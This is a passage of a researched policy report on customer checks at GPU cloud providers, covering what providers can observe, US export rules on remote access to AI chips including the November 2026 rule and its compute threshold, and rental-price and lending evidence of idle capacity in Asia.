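# Customer checks at GPU clouds when paying customers are scarce

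## What does a GPU cloud check about its customers, and what can it see?

A GPU cloud is a company that rents out the AI chips in its data centers, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), over the internet. A developer can rent them to train or run an AI model without owning hardware or living in the country where it is located. Several laws and proposals for overseeing AI therefore rely on GPU clouds to find out who is using the chips. The usual method is know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice that began in banking, in which a provider establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service.

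These checks cost money and occasionally lose the provider a sale. Providers with idle capacity (installed chips that no customer is paying for) may be tempted to skimp on them. How much that would matter depends on what a good check catches and what a provider can see about its customers without one.

### Who sells, and how customers sign up

Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that rent out AI chips alongside databases, storage and much else. Neoclouds are smaller, specialise in AI chips and often use borrowed money. The first neoclouds often grew out of 3D rendering farms or cryptocurrency mining, according to Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* (2026). Some small data-center operators rent out their own chips, while others only house servers that belong to a tenant. Resellers rent capacity from a provider and rent it out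 to others. Online marketplaces match renters with chip owners.

The categories overlap. CoreWeave is one of the largest neoclouds, and its *Terms of Service* allow authorised resale under a partner or reseller program. Resale separates the customer, who signs the contract, from the end user, the person or company that uses the chips, so a provider can know its customer very well and still know nothing about the end user.

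Signing up for a GPU cloud can be as simple as opening an account with any web service. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that renters on the Vast.ai marketplace can pay by credit card or through the cryptocurrency services Coinbase and crypto.com. Renters don't learn much about the seller either, because Vast.ai discloses the country a machine is in but not who operates it. The reviewers had to guess who hosted their Czech test machine from its internet address.

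Large customers negotiate their contracts. CoreWeave's master agreement with Meta uses order forms and provides for machines reserved for Meta's exclusive use. Even under this agreement, a Meta affiliate can join fairly easily, since it becomes bound by entering into an order form or merely by using on-demand capacity.

During the chip shortage, Heim and Egan (2023) wrote in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. They wrote it as a comment on export rules for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, and gave the scarcity of chips as the reason. In a glut, when providers hold much idle capacity and cut prices to fill it, that reason would no longer apply, and sales staff might lose an occasion to get to know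 the buyer. This is an inference, and it probably doesn't hold for the very largest orders, where the provider often designs the cluster around the customer.

### A full check, step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts a list of checks from banking rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a similar list for companies that export chips. Both lists describe what a company ought to do, so they aren't evidence that GPU clouds routinely do it.

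A provider first checks a customer's identity by collecting the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of directors and senior managers, then comparing them with government registries. Egan and Heim point out that customers will generally have these papers at hand for their banks, so this step should be quick. A shell company can also pass it easily, because its incorporation papers are real. Forgery is getting easier too. Heim and colleagues noted in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that websites were already advertising AI-generated photos of fake IDs, and that the same method might produce fake business documents. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the checks chip exporters do today mostly stop at collecting documents and information.

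The next check is for the customer's beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, from early 2024, counts any individual who holds at least 25 percent of the ownership interests or exercises substantial control. If a firm has five equal shareholders, none of them reaches 25 percent, so the provider has to judge who really controls it. This can take considerable work, because the provider may have to follow a chain of filings through several countries. Commercial software searches corporate records for links to restricted firms, but Avellar and Grunewald caution that a platform with old or incomplete data may miss a sophisticated buyer. Banks sometimes commission an intelligence report on higher-risk customers, and Heim and colleagues think GPU clouds may need to do the same when a well-funded customer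 is trying to hide.

Once the provider has the names, it screens them against government lists, mostly with software. These include the Entity List, on which BIS names parties that need a licence to receive certain US goods, and the Treasury Department's sanctions lists. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points to a 50 percent ownership rule that extends the restrictions of some lists to subsidiaries. Mistakes in identifying a customer's owners therefore carry over into the screening. A company founded last month will also not appear on any list.

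The provider also asks what the chips are for, and can compare the answer with the customer's line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology lab with unusually heavy computing use. Making the comparison takes skill because registry filings and annual reports are hard to get in some countries, so the two researchers would give the work to outside auditors with local expertise. They still rate the check's effectiveness as low, against medium for an enhanced check of identity and ownership. A buyer can set up or acquire a front company whose business would explain the heavy use. The ratings are their judgement and do not come from a test.

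Checking the source of payment should cost little, since the provider has to collect the money anyway. Egan and Heim treat unclear funding as a possible warning sign, and the customer might then have to explain where its capital comes from or lose access. A card or bank transfer at least means that some bank has dealt with the payer. If the payer is a reseller, though, the provider can trace the money only to the reseller's account.

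Finally, a customer who passed a light check for eight chips may want eight hundred a year later. Heim and Egan propose automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of a computing threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing a full check would lose access. A provider can do this cheaply by metering usage. But a customer who splits work across several providers, or across accounts that one provider fails to link, may never trigger a warning.

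The only public figures on what these checks cost are aggregate totals from banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion for all financial-crime compliance at US financial institutions in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Those totals include much work that a GPU cloud would never do, and they aren't broken down by customer. Avellar and Grunewald discuss cost only qualitatively, but they call screening and risk analysis resource-intensive and recommend automating them.

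Judging by a rough calculation, the size of the order matters more than the exact price of the check. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, eight chips for a day bring in $960, while 512 chips for thirty days bring in about $1.8 million. An afternoon of a compliance officer's time would cost a good part of the margin on the first order and a negligible part on the second. If so, small self-service customers get a minimal check whether chips are scarce or plentiful.

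### What a provider sees without reading customer data

A provider cannot bill without measuring. It knows how many chips of which type each customer has, and for how many hours, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter these records. From them the provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak in use × seconds

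An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. A customer running 48,000 of them at 40 percent of that peak for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, would perform roughly 10^26 operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that reached this size. Heim and Egan put the cost of such a run at $350 million or more at the prices of the time and concluded that a provider would likely notice it. This way of estimating operations covers everything the customer did, so it sets an upper limit on the size of any single job but doesn't show whether the customer did one huge training run or a hundred smaller ones.

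Providers also log the internet addresses, devices, time zones and languages of the people who sign in. These records can reveal a customer who claims to be in one country but works from another, though customers can fake much of this information.

Providers can also see the data used to keep a cluster running well, such as power draw and the traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and learned that providers often already collect such data and use it to understand and tune customers' workloads. The patterns give clues to the type of job. Training keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and most of its traffic stays inside the cluster. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, sends a steady flow of replies to many outside addresses and tends to dip at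 night.

It is less clear how far a provider can trust these clues. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers distinguished AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers in this field had mostly run the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data center. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Customers can also disguise a job, though this usually makes it less efficient. Researchers are still working on how to detect disguised jobs. The test data in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) include 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as inference or as non-AI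 work.

What a provider can see depends on what it rents out. Clouds commonly divide a server into virtual machines using a hypervisor, a layer of software between the customer and the hardware. The provider controls the hypervisor and can use it to measure what is happening on the server. A customer who rents a bare machine ("bare metal") gets the whole server without the hypervisor and controls all the software on it, including the operating system and the chip drivers. The provider must then take most of its measurements from outside the server. Heim and colleagues class two of the most informative signals as difficult to collect on bare metal. These are how heavily each chip's cores and memory are being used, and the chip's own counts of the calculations it performs. The provider still has its billing records and control of the network, and it can still measure power use.

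Bare machines are a large part of what neoclouds sell, because a hypervisor reduces performance somewhat. Cisco describes the difference between neoclouds and hyperscalers this way, but it sells security products for bare-metal clouds and so has reason to emphasise the difference. If Cisco is right, neoclouds, which specialise in AI chips, see less of each job than hyperscalers do.

Operators that only house a tenant's servers presumably see even less: power use, the network connection and who walks through the door. They have to use contracts to get information they cannot observe. Greenberg Traurig advises them to find out who owns and uses the chips, review visitor logs, require periodic certificates about how customers use the service and secure a right to audit.

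Even a well-equipped hyperscaler usually cannot see the purpose of a job. Training a model for drug design may look the same from outside as training one for weapons research, and providers promise not to inspect the job itself. In a CoreWeave master agreement that appears in Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, the company promises not to access customer data except to provide the service or where the law requires it. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which uses hardware features to make it technically impossible for them to inspect the job.

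A GPU cloud can't see the end user behind a reseller when the reseller holds the account. The invoice carries the reseller's name, and the meter may show only the combined usage of all its clients. Some intermediaries leave the end user visible. In one mode of dstack, a service that manages computing jobs, customers connect their own cloud accounts, so the cloud still has a direct account with each of them.

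### What published terms require

Terms of service record what customers promise and what the provider reserves the right to do, but they are weaker evidence of what the provider checks.

San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) govern a marketplace where customers buy blocks of time on AI chips. A customer submits an application, completes an onboarding process that the terms do not describe, and pays by card or in advance. The customer also warrants that neither it nor its owners, affiliates or beneficiaries are on the Entity List or a sanctions list, and that it is not acting for anyone who is. The country clause names places such as Iran, North Korea and Russia but not China, so a Chinese company on no list could truthfully sign that warranty. A separate clause, however, makes all use subject to US export law. Customers may not give third parties access, and they need permission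 to resell unused time on the marketplace. The company may monitor use to verify compliance. It disclaims any warranty about the "identity, character or conduct" of its customers, but this limits its liability and does not prove that it skips the checks.

CoreWeave's documents rely similarly on the customer's word. Its *ARENA TOS*, the terms for one of its services, requires the customer to warrant that its registration details are accurate, including those about any end user, and that it is not on any restricted list. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* makes the customer responsible for violations by its end users, so CoreWeave can hold someone responsible afterwards without having to know the end user beforehand. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, requires customers to supply information about their content on reasonable request so that it can verify compliance. The clause does not show how often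 AWS makes such requests.

MicroDC, a small marketplace and the least known of these companies, has the strictest sign-up rule. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require everyone who rents or offers chips to provide a government ID and pass a liveness check, which confirms that the person is physically present. Larger companies therefore don't necessarily publish stricter rules. MicroDC's rule still doesn't solve the harder problem of finding out whom a person works for, since an ID shows only that the person exists.

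Some restrictions on a provider come from its contracts with suppliers. NAISS, Sweden's academic supercomputing organisation, says in its policy *Export Control and Sanctions* (2026) that its contracts with hardware and software vendors require it to follow US export restrictions, in addition to Swedish and EU law.

Actual practice is much harder to find out about. The terms from San Francisco Compute and MicroDC predate the BIS interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, in force since 19 November 2026 (the November 2026 rule), so the companies may now check more than their terms suggest. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that no major provider published its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage. Providers also do not seem to publish figures on how many applicants they turn away, how long a check takes or how often they recheck existing customers, which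 would be even more useful. The six interviews are some of the best direct evidence available, but they date from a time when chips were in short supply.

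## What does the law require a provider to check?

None of the United States, the EU, Singapore, Malaysia or Japan appears to require GPU clouds to run the full series of checks on every customer, as banks must. The strongest duty in force comes from the November 2026 rule, which requires data centers outside the United States to find out whether they are renting a large amount of computing power to companies from China or about twenty other countries. Skipping the other checks usually breaks no law, so a provider could most easily cut those when customers are scarce.

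Sanctions are the main exception. US providers may not serve people or companies that the Treasury Department has blocked, however small the order, and a provider can be liable even if it did not know whom it was serving. Sanctions law doesn't prescribe a procedure, but providers screen names because a mistake could be expensive.

### The rules before November 2026

For years, US export law did not cover renting out computing power. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud did not fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. An export meant that hardware, software or controlled technology left the country, and a customer in Shanghai who logged in to a server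 in Malaysia received none of these.

For chip sales, by contrast, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country, even if the company itself is somewhere else. D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (January 2025) lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance in May 2026 to make clear that this requirement still applied. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covers servers containing the chips.

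A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a US licence to buy eight H100s but could rent eight thousand from a Singaporean data center without one.

The US government did try to regulate renting, using emergency powers instead of export controls. An executive order of January 2021, prompted by foreign hackers' use of rented American servers, required the Department of Commerce to write rules for verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers. The department proposed them three years later. Besides applying the 25 percent ownership test, each US provider would have had to keep a written identification programme, certify it every year, and make sure that its foreign resellers ran such programmes too. The rules would have covered orders of any size, including free trials. In response to a second executive order, from 2023, the department also proposed that providers report foreign customers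 who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department appears never to have issued a final version. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. He left the 2021 order in place, so the department could in principle still finish the part about identity. The proposal would have mattered more for small accounts and resellers than anything now in force.

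The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 mainly governed how many chips could go to each country. It sorted countries into three tiers and, according to Perkins Coie, set a quota of 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 high-end chips. TPP (total processing performance) is the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. A country could double its quota through commitments between governments. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so GPU clouds never had to comply with it. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

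In May 2025, BIS also gave chip sellers a list of warning signs, including a buyer that had never received such chips before the controls began in October 2022 and a data center that could not confirm it had the power and cooling for the chips it was ordering. It also warned that sellers might need a licence if they knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese weapons or military-intelligence work. Guidance like this creates no new licence requirement, but a seller that ignores a published warning sign will find it harder to claim later that it did not know. Under most of this guidance, the chip seller checks the GPU cloud, which is its customer.

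In January 2026 the US relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would deny licences for certain AI chips, but it now decides case by case under strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The conditions include independent testing of the chips in the United States and sufficient security procedures at the recipient (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). These procedures include know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which are meant to keep the Chinese recipient from renting the chips to users whom the US wants to exclude. A Chinese company is therefore responsible for a check that serves American policy. It has a reason to cooperate if it wants more chips, but US officials would presumably find it hard to inspect its checks.

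### How the November 2026 rule works

The November 2026 rule narrows the gap between buying and renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 19 November with immediate effect and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

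Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data center that will give certain entities direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power. These are entities with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule controls the chips and doesn't declare that renting out computing power is an export. BIS decides on each licence application case by case.

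Before a data center opens, the company supplying its chips is mainly responsible for finding out whom the data center intends to serve. Once the chips are running, the data center is responsible too. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought its chips for local customers and then signs a large Chinese one. The rule treats this change of use as a transfer even though the chips haven't moved, and the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. The requirement also applies if a foreign manufacturer built the server around the US chip, because the usual exemption for small amounts of US content is not available.

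In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials may infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards or wilfully avoids facts. Suppose a neocloud in Thailand rents 2,000 H100s to a month-old Singapore company that pays from an account in Hong Kong and whose engineers sign in from Hangzhou. A signed statement that the customer isn't Chinese would probably not protect the neocloud.

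A provider that has seen nothing suspicious is in a much better position. BIS's longstanding guidance says that exporters have no general duty to verify what a customer tells them unless there are warning signs or an express requirement. It also warns them not to block information they would normally receive. That warning covers a manager who tells the sales team to stop asking who owns a customer, but it is less clear how it applies to a provider that never set up a way to ask.

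**The duty to investigate.** The new rule seems meant to address that case. According to its summary, data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries are "required to perform robust due diligence on their customers", including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau. The summary describes this investigation as part of complying with the licence requirement. It doesn't specify which documents to collect or how many layers of owners to trace, so a provider short of customers might interpret "robust" loosely.

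The test for needing a licence, which looks at the customer's ultimate parent, is narrower than the investigation. A Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou clearly needs a licence. A Singapore startup owned by three individuals in Hangzhou has no parent company, so on a literal reading it may not need one. The investigation should still identify the three owners, and a careful provider would then ask where the company is really run from. Minority stakes raise a similar problem, since a Chinese investor with 30 percent of a company may have a lot of influence without being its parent.

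The rule covers **direct or indirect access**, so it includes access through resellers. If a Malaysian provider rents 1,000 H100s to a local reseller, which rents them to a Chinese developer, the provider is giving the developer indirect access. It needs a licence if it knows this, in the broad legal sense of "knows". But the provider often can't tell who the reseller's customers are, so the strength of this part of the rule depends heavily on whether "robust due diligence" includes asking resellers for their client lists. The 2024 proposal was more definite, because it would have required foreign resellers to identify their customers.

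The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users. BIS exempts them because it says they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to police, because a Chinese internet company may use the same kind of chip to run a recommender and to train language models, and the provider may have to take the company's word for which it is doing.

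**Existing services.** A data center that was serving such customers on a large scale before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. As the rule is worded, applying by then isn't enough, so a provider also depends on how quickly BIS answers. A provider that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which threatens its supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster finds that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind, so providers may be unsure how much trouble their existing contracts could cause them.

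Separately, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that chips will end up with someone else. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American hyperscaler can therefore stock its Malaysian data center without this licence, while a Malaysian neocloud cannot. The exemption doesn't cover the remote-access control, so the hyperscaler would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from there.

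### How many chips reach the threshold?

A "significant" volume of computing power means more than 12,000,000 TPP. For a single chip, the calculation is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. If a chip can work at several levels of precision, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP therefore allows up to 757 H100s, enough to fill 94 standard eight-chip servers.

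It takes fewer newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, each capable of about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is 60,000 TPP per chip and 4,320,000 per rack, so two racks stay under the limit but three exceed it.

| Hardware | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Most full racks within the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | Sold mainly in servers of eight |
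| GB200 NVL72 | 40,000 | 300 | 4 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 60,000 | 200 | 2 |

These sums use Nvidia's published peak speeds without "sparsity", a technique that raises the advertised speed by skipping some calculations. Nvidia's announced figures for its newer Vera Rubin rack imply between 10 and 14.4 million TPP, depending on which of two speeds counts, so a single rack would come close to the limit or exceed it.

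A cluster of 757 H100s is large for a startup but small for a leading AI developer. Developers often train models with 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at about half its 8-bit speed. At 40 percent of that 16-bit peak, the cluster would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, and about a year for one of 10^25. Renting it for thirty days at the earlier price of $5 per chip-hour would cost $2.7 million, so the cost of a proper check doesn't justify skipping it. But a provider with idle chips would be reluctant to lose an order of that size.

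TPP measures processing speed and does not account for how long the chips are rented. On the face of it, a customer could rent 700 H100s for two years without reaching the threshold but would exceed it by renting 800 for a weekend.

It is less certain whether a provider has to count chips separately for each customer or add them up across a data center. The rule's background section describes access for "an entity", but its summary refers to "companies", and Morrison Foerster describes a total for a data center's access by such companies. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would all be well below the threshold individually, but their combined total would far exceed it. Counting across the data center seems safer for a provider, but to keep count it would have to know where each customer's parent company is, even for small self-service accounts.

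The total also covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't escape the rule by putting 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings. A customer could still rent 700 from each of several unconnected providers, none of which would see the others' share. This would be a poor way to train one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly. It might work well for inference, which the rule is also meant to limit, because separate sites can each run a copy of the finished model.

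### Data centers inside the United States

The November 2026 rule does not cover a US data center whose chips stay in the country. Its wording on this point is confusing because the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to data centers "wherever located" in one passage and to "overseas" and "foreign" ones elsewhere.

"Wherever located" must mean in any foreign country, including close US allies, because the three actions that need a licence all involve a foreign country. An export takes an item out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a foreign country. Buying a chip and running it in Virginia is none of these, and a chip arriving in Virginia from a factory in Taiwan is an import. BIS's announcement also describes the target as "data centers in third countries".

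Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reach the same result in *No Red Flags*, an article from 4 December. They write that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The case is harder if an operator links a site in Virginia with one in Malaysia. The Virginia chips might then count towards the Malaysian site's total, since the definition of linked data centers doesn't obviously exclude this.

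A provider serving a Chinese developer may thus need a licence for 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not for the same number in Virginia. This makes some sense if the main worry is chips disappearing, since they are easier to track in the United States, but less if the worry is what the developer does with the computing power. The 2024 proposal would have covered the Virginia case.

Congress may still close the gap through the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the 2018 law behind US export controls to let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote access to a controlled item, such as through a cloud service, much as it regulates shipments. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation in December, so it is not yet law. Providers would not have to check anything under the act until BIS used the new power. But BIS would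 no longer have to tie its rules to whether a chip moves or changes use abroad, and it could probably cover data centers in the United States.

### Duties in other countries

Laws elsewhere also regulate shipments of chips more closely than remote access to them. The rest of this section covers the main duties, but sanctions, telecoms or security law may contain narrower ones.

The EU's AI Act places its duties on companies that develop or deploy AI. A developer of a general-purpose model faces extra obligations if the model poses systemic risk, which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The act does not require the cloud company that rented out the chips to identify the developer or report the training run. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to secure their systems and report serious incidents. It also requires identity checks of people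 who register internet domain names, but not of people who rent servers. EU sanctions still forbid providers to make funds or economic resources available to listed parties.

Singapore and Japan require licenses to export sensitive goods and technology, but neither appears to treat ordinary chip rental as an export or to have a general know-your-customer rule for GPU clouds. In July 2025, Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance US AI chips. A Chinese company that rents such chips while they stay in Malaysia apparently does not need one.

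US rules fill part of this gap because they apply to US chips abroad. Contracts can too, such as the vendor agreements that bind Sweden's NAISS. A Malaysian provider with a large Chinese customer may therefore have a strict duty under US law but none under Malaysian law. In that case, the Malaysian government has little legal reason to look into the matter. The US government appears to have foreseen this. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

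The table shows the law as of December 2026. "Chinese or other D:5 company" means any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

| Who must check | Whom or what | Above what size | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US provider | Customers under US sanctions | Any size | In force; the law bans the dealing but prescribes no procedure |
| Owner or operator of a data center outside the US | Whether customers, direct or indirect, are Chinese or other D:5 companies | 12,000,000 TPP (757 H100s) at one data center or linked ones | In force; existing services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence |
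| Supplier of chips to such a data center | Whom the data center will serve | Same | In force |
| Exporter of advanced chips | Whether the buyer is a Chinese or other D:5 company | No general minimum | In force since November 2023 |
| Exporter of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Whether the buyer has a US headquarters or ultimate parent | No general minimum | In force; US buyers exempt if reports are filed |
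| Chinese recipient of chips under the January 2026 policy | Its own customers | Depends on the licence | Condition of some licences |
| US cloud provider and its foreign resellers | Every foreign customer | Any size | Proposed in January 2024; not in force |
| Data center inside the US | Foreign customers not under sanctions | None | No general KYC duty |
| Data center outside the US, within the threshold | Chinese or other D:5 companies | None | No remote-access licence needed, but the operator has to know enough to keep count |
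| Provider in the EU, Singapore, Malaysia or Japan | Customers in general | None | No general KYC duty apparent in domestic law; sanctions and US chip rules still apply |

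## Are buyers scarce, and for which providers?

Most GPU clouds do not seem to have been short of customers in late 2026. Newer chips rented for far more than they had a year earlier, and companies that ordered them had to wait several months. The clear exception was in Asia, where the November 2026 rule left some providers with capacity they had meant for Chinese customers. Some small providers elsewhere probably had idle chips too, but there is much less evidence about them.

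The best measure would be the share of each provider's chips that customers are paying for. Providers rarely publish this figure, so outsiders rely on prices, loans and what people in the industry tell reporters.

### Rental prices since 2023

There has already been one glut of H100s. Chips were scarce in 2023, when Heim and Egan assumed a price of $5 an hour. In October 2024 Eugene Cheah, who runs a company that hosts AI models, wrote in *$2 H100s* that the price had dropped from $8 an hour to about $2. He attributed the drop partly to companies that had reserved more chips than they needed and were renting out the surplus. So in a glut, some of a provider's customers may become resellers.

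H100 rental prices have since recovered somewhat. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of transactions at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. Negotiated discounts might explain the gap, or the two samples may cover different providers.

The most useful series for the B300, an Nvidia chip one generation newer, comes from Liquid Compute. This New York startup is building an exchange for computing capacity and says it tracks more than 200 data-center companies. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) gives its index at three dates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a separate series of "implied" prices.

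| Date | Chip | Price per chip-hour | Source and kind of price |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 2023 | H100 | $5.00 | Heim and Egan, assumption |
| October 2024 | H100 | about $2 | Cheah, resale offers |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | EconoTimes, transaction index |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $3.53 | EconoTimes, median advertised price |
| November 2025 | B300 | $4.55 | The Business Times, Liquid Compute |
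| End of October 2026 | B300 | $7.72 | The Business Times, Liquid Compute index |
| 24 November 2026 | B300 | $7.19 | The Business Times, Liquid Compute index |
| 28 November 2026 | B300 | $10.85 | EconoTimes, implied price |

Only prices within one series are safe to compare. The last two rows are four days apart and differ by half.

According to Liquid Compute, the B300's price rose 70 percent in a year and then fell 7 percent in less than a month. The H100's price fell much further, by three-quarters according to Cheah. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, expects the B300's price to keep falling, but his startup plans to run an exchange for spare capacity and would benefit if people believed there was a lot of it.

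In the week to 28 November, the implied price of the B300 fell 5.7 percent, while that of the B200, a close relative, rose 4.7 percent and those of the H100 and H200 also rose. If demand were weakening everywhere, the older chips' prices would probably have fallen too. Asian providers may have bought mainly B300s for their Chinese customers, which would concentrate the surplus in that model, but one week of prices isn't enough to confirm this.

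Delivery times also suggest a shortage of chips. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper China Times that new B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive and GB300 orders 14 to 26 weeks. A developer that needs B300s sooner has to rent them from someone who already has them, which helps any provider that has spare chips and that the developer is willing to use.

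### The loss of Chinese customers

Chinese companies were among the main renters of AI chips in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32 percent of the data-center capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant, or 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. The range is wide because nobody publishes the data. Both figures cover data centers in general, so the Chinese share of AI chips could be quite different. She also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 is rented abroad.

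After the November 2026 rule, providers outside the United States needed a licence to keep serving these customers on a large scale. Reports of the immediate effect describe lost cloud business, operators trying to offload capacity or chips, and stalled loans.

The largest figure for lost business is $12.58 billion of AI cloud contracts and other business delayed or cancelled. It comes from SemiAnalysis, as reported in a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The summary does not separate delays from cancellations or show how many years of revenue the figure covers. A B300 rented all year at $7.19 an hour brings in about $63,000, so the figure corresponds to roughly 200,000 B300s if it is one year's revenue, or about 40,000 if it is the total value of five-year contracts. Some of those chips may never have reached a data center.

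SemiAnalysis's 4 December article also gives a figure of about $11 billion for 2026. Nanos and colleagues take it from public trade statistics on servers, so it is not a second estimate of lost cloud business and can't be added to the first.

Reports that operators are selling up are harder to verify. Jain told Bloomberg, in a story The Business Times carried on 25 November, that neoclouds in the Asia-Pacific region with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US", but he declined to name any sellers or buyers. Nine days later, Nanos and colleagues wrote, without naming a source, that operators with Chinese tenants were "reportedly" trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A provider that rents its capacity to an American customer is still a GPU cloud with customers to check, whereas one that sells its chips is not, and the new owner of the chips may be more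 or less careful.

The evidence on loans is more specific. Bloomberg reported on 25 November that four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. It did not report any as cancelled. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a Chinese summary, lists four loans that add up to the same total:

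- $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital. Lenders postponed their review.
- $480 million for Aolani, a Singapore neocloud. Banks had further questions.
- $372 million for the data-center company Digital Halo. One bank dropped out.
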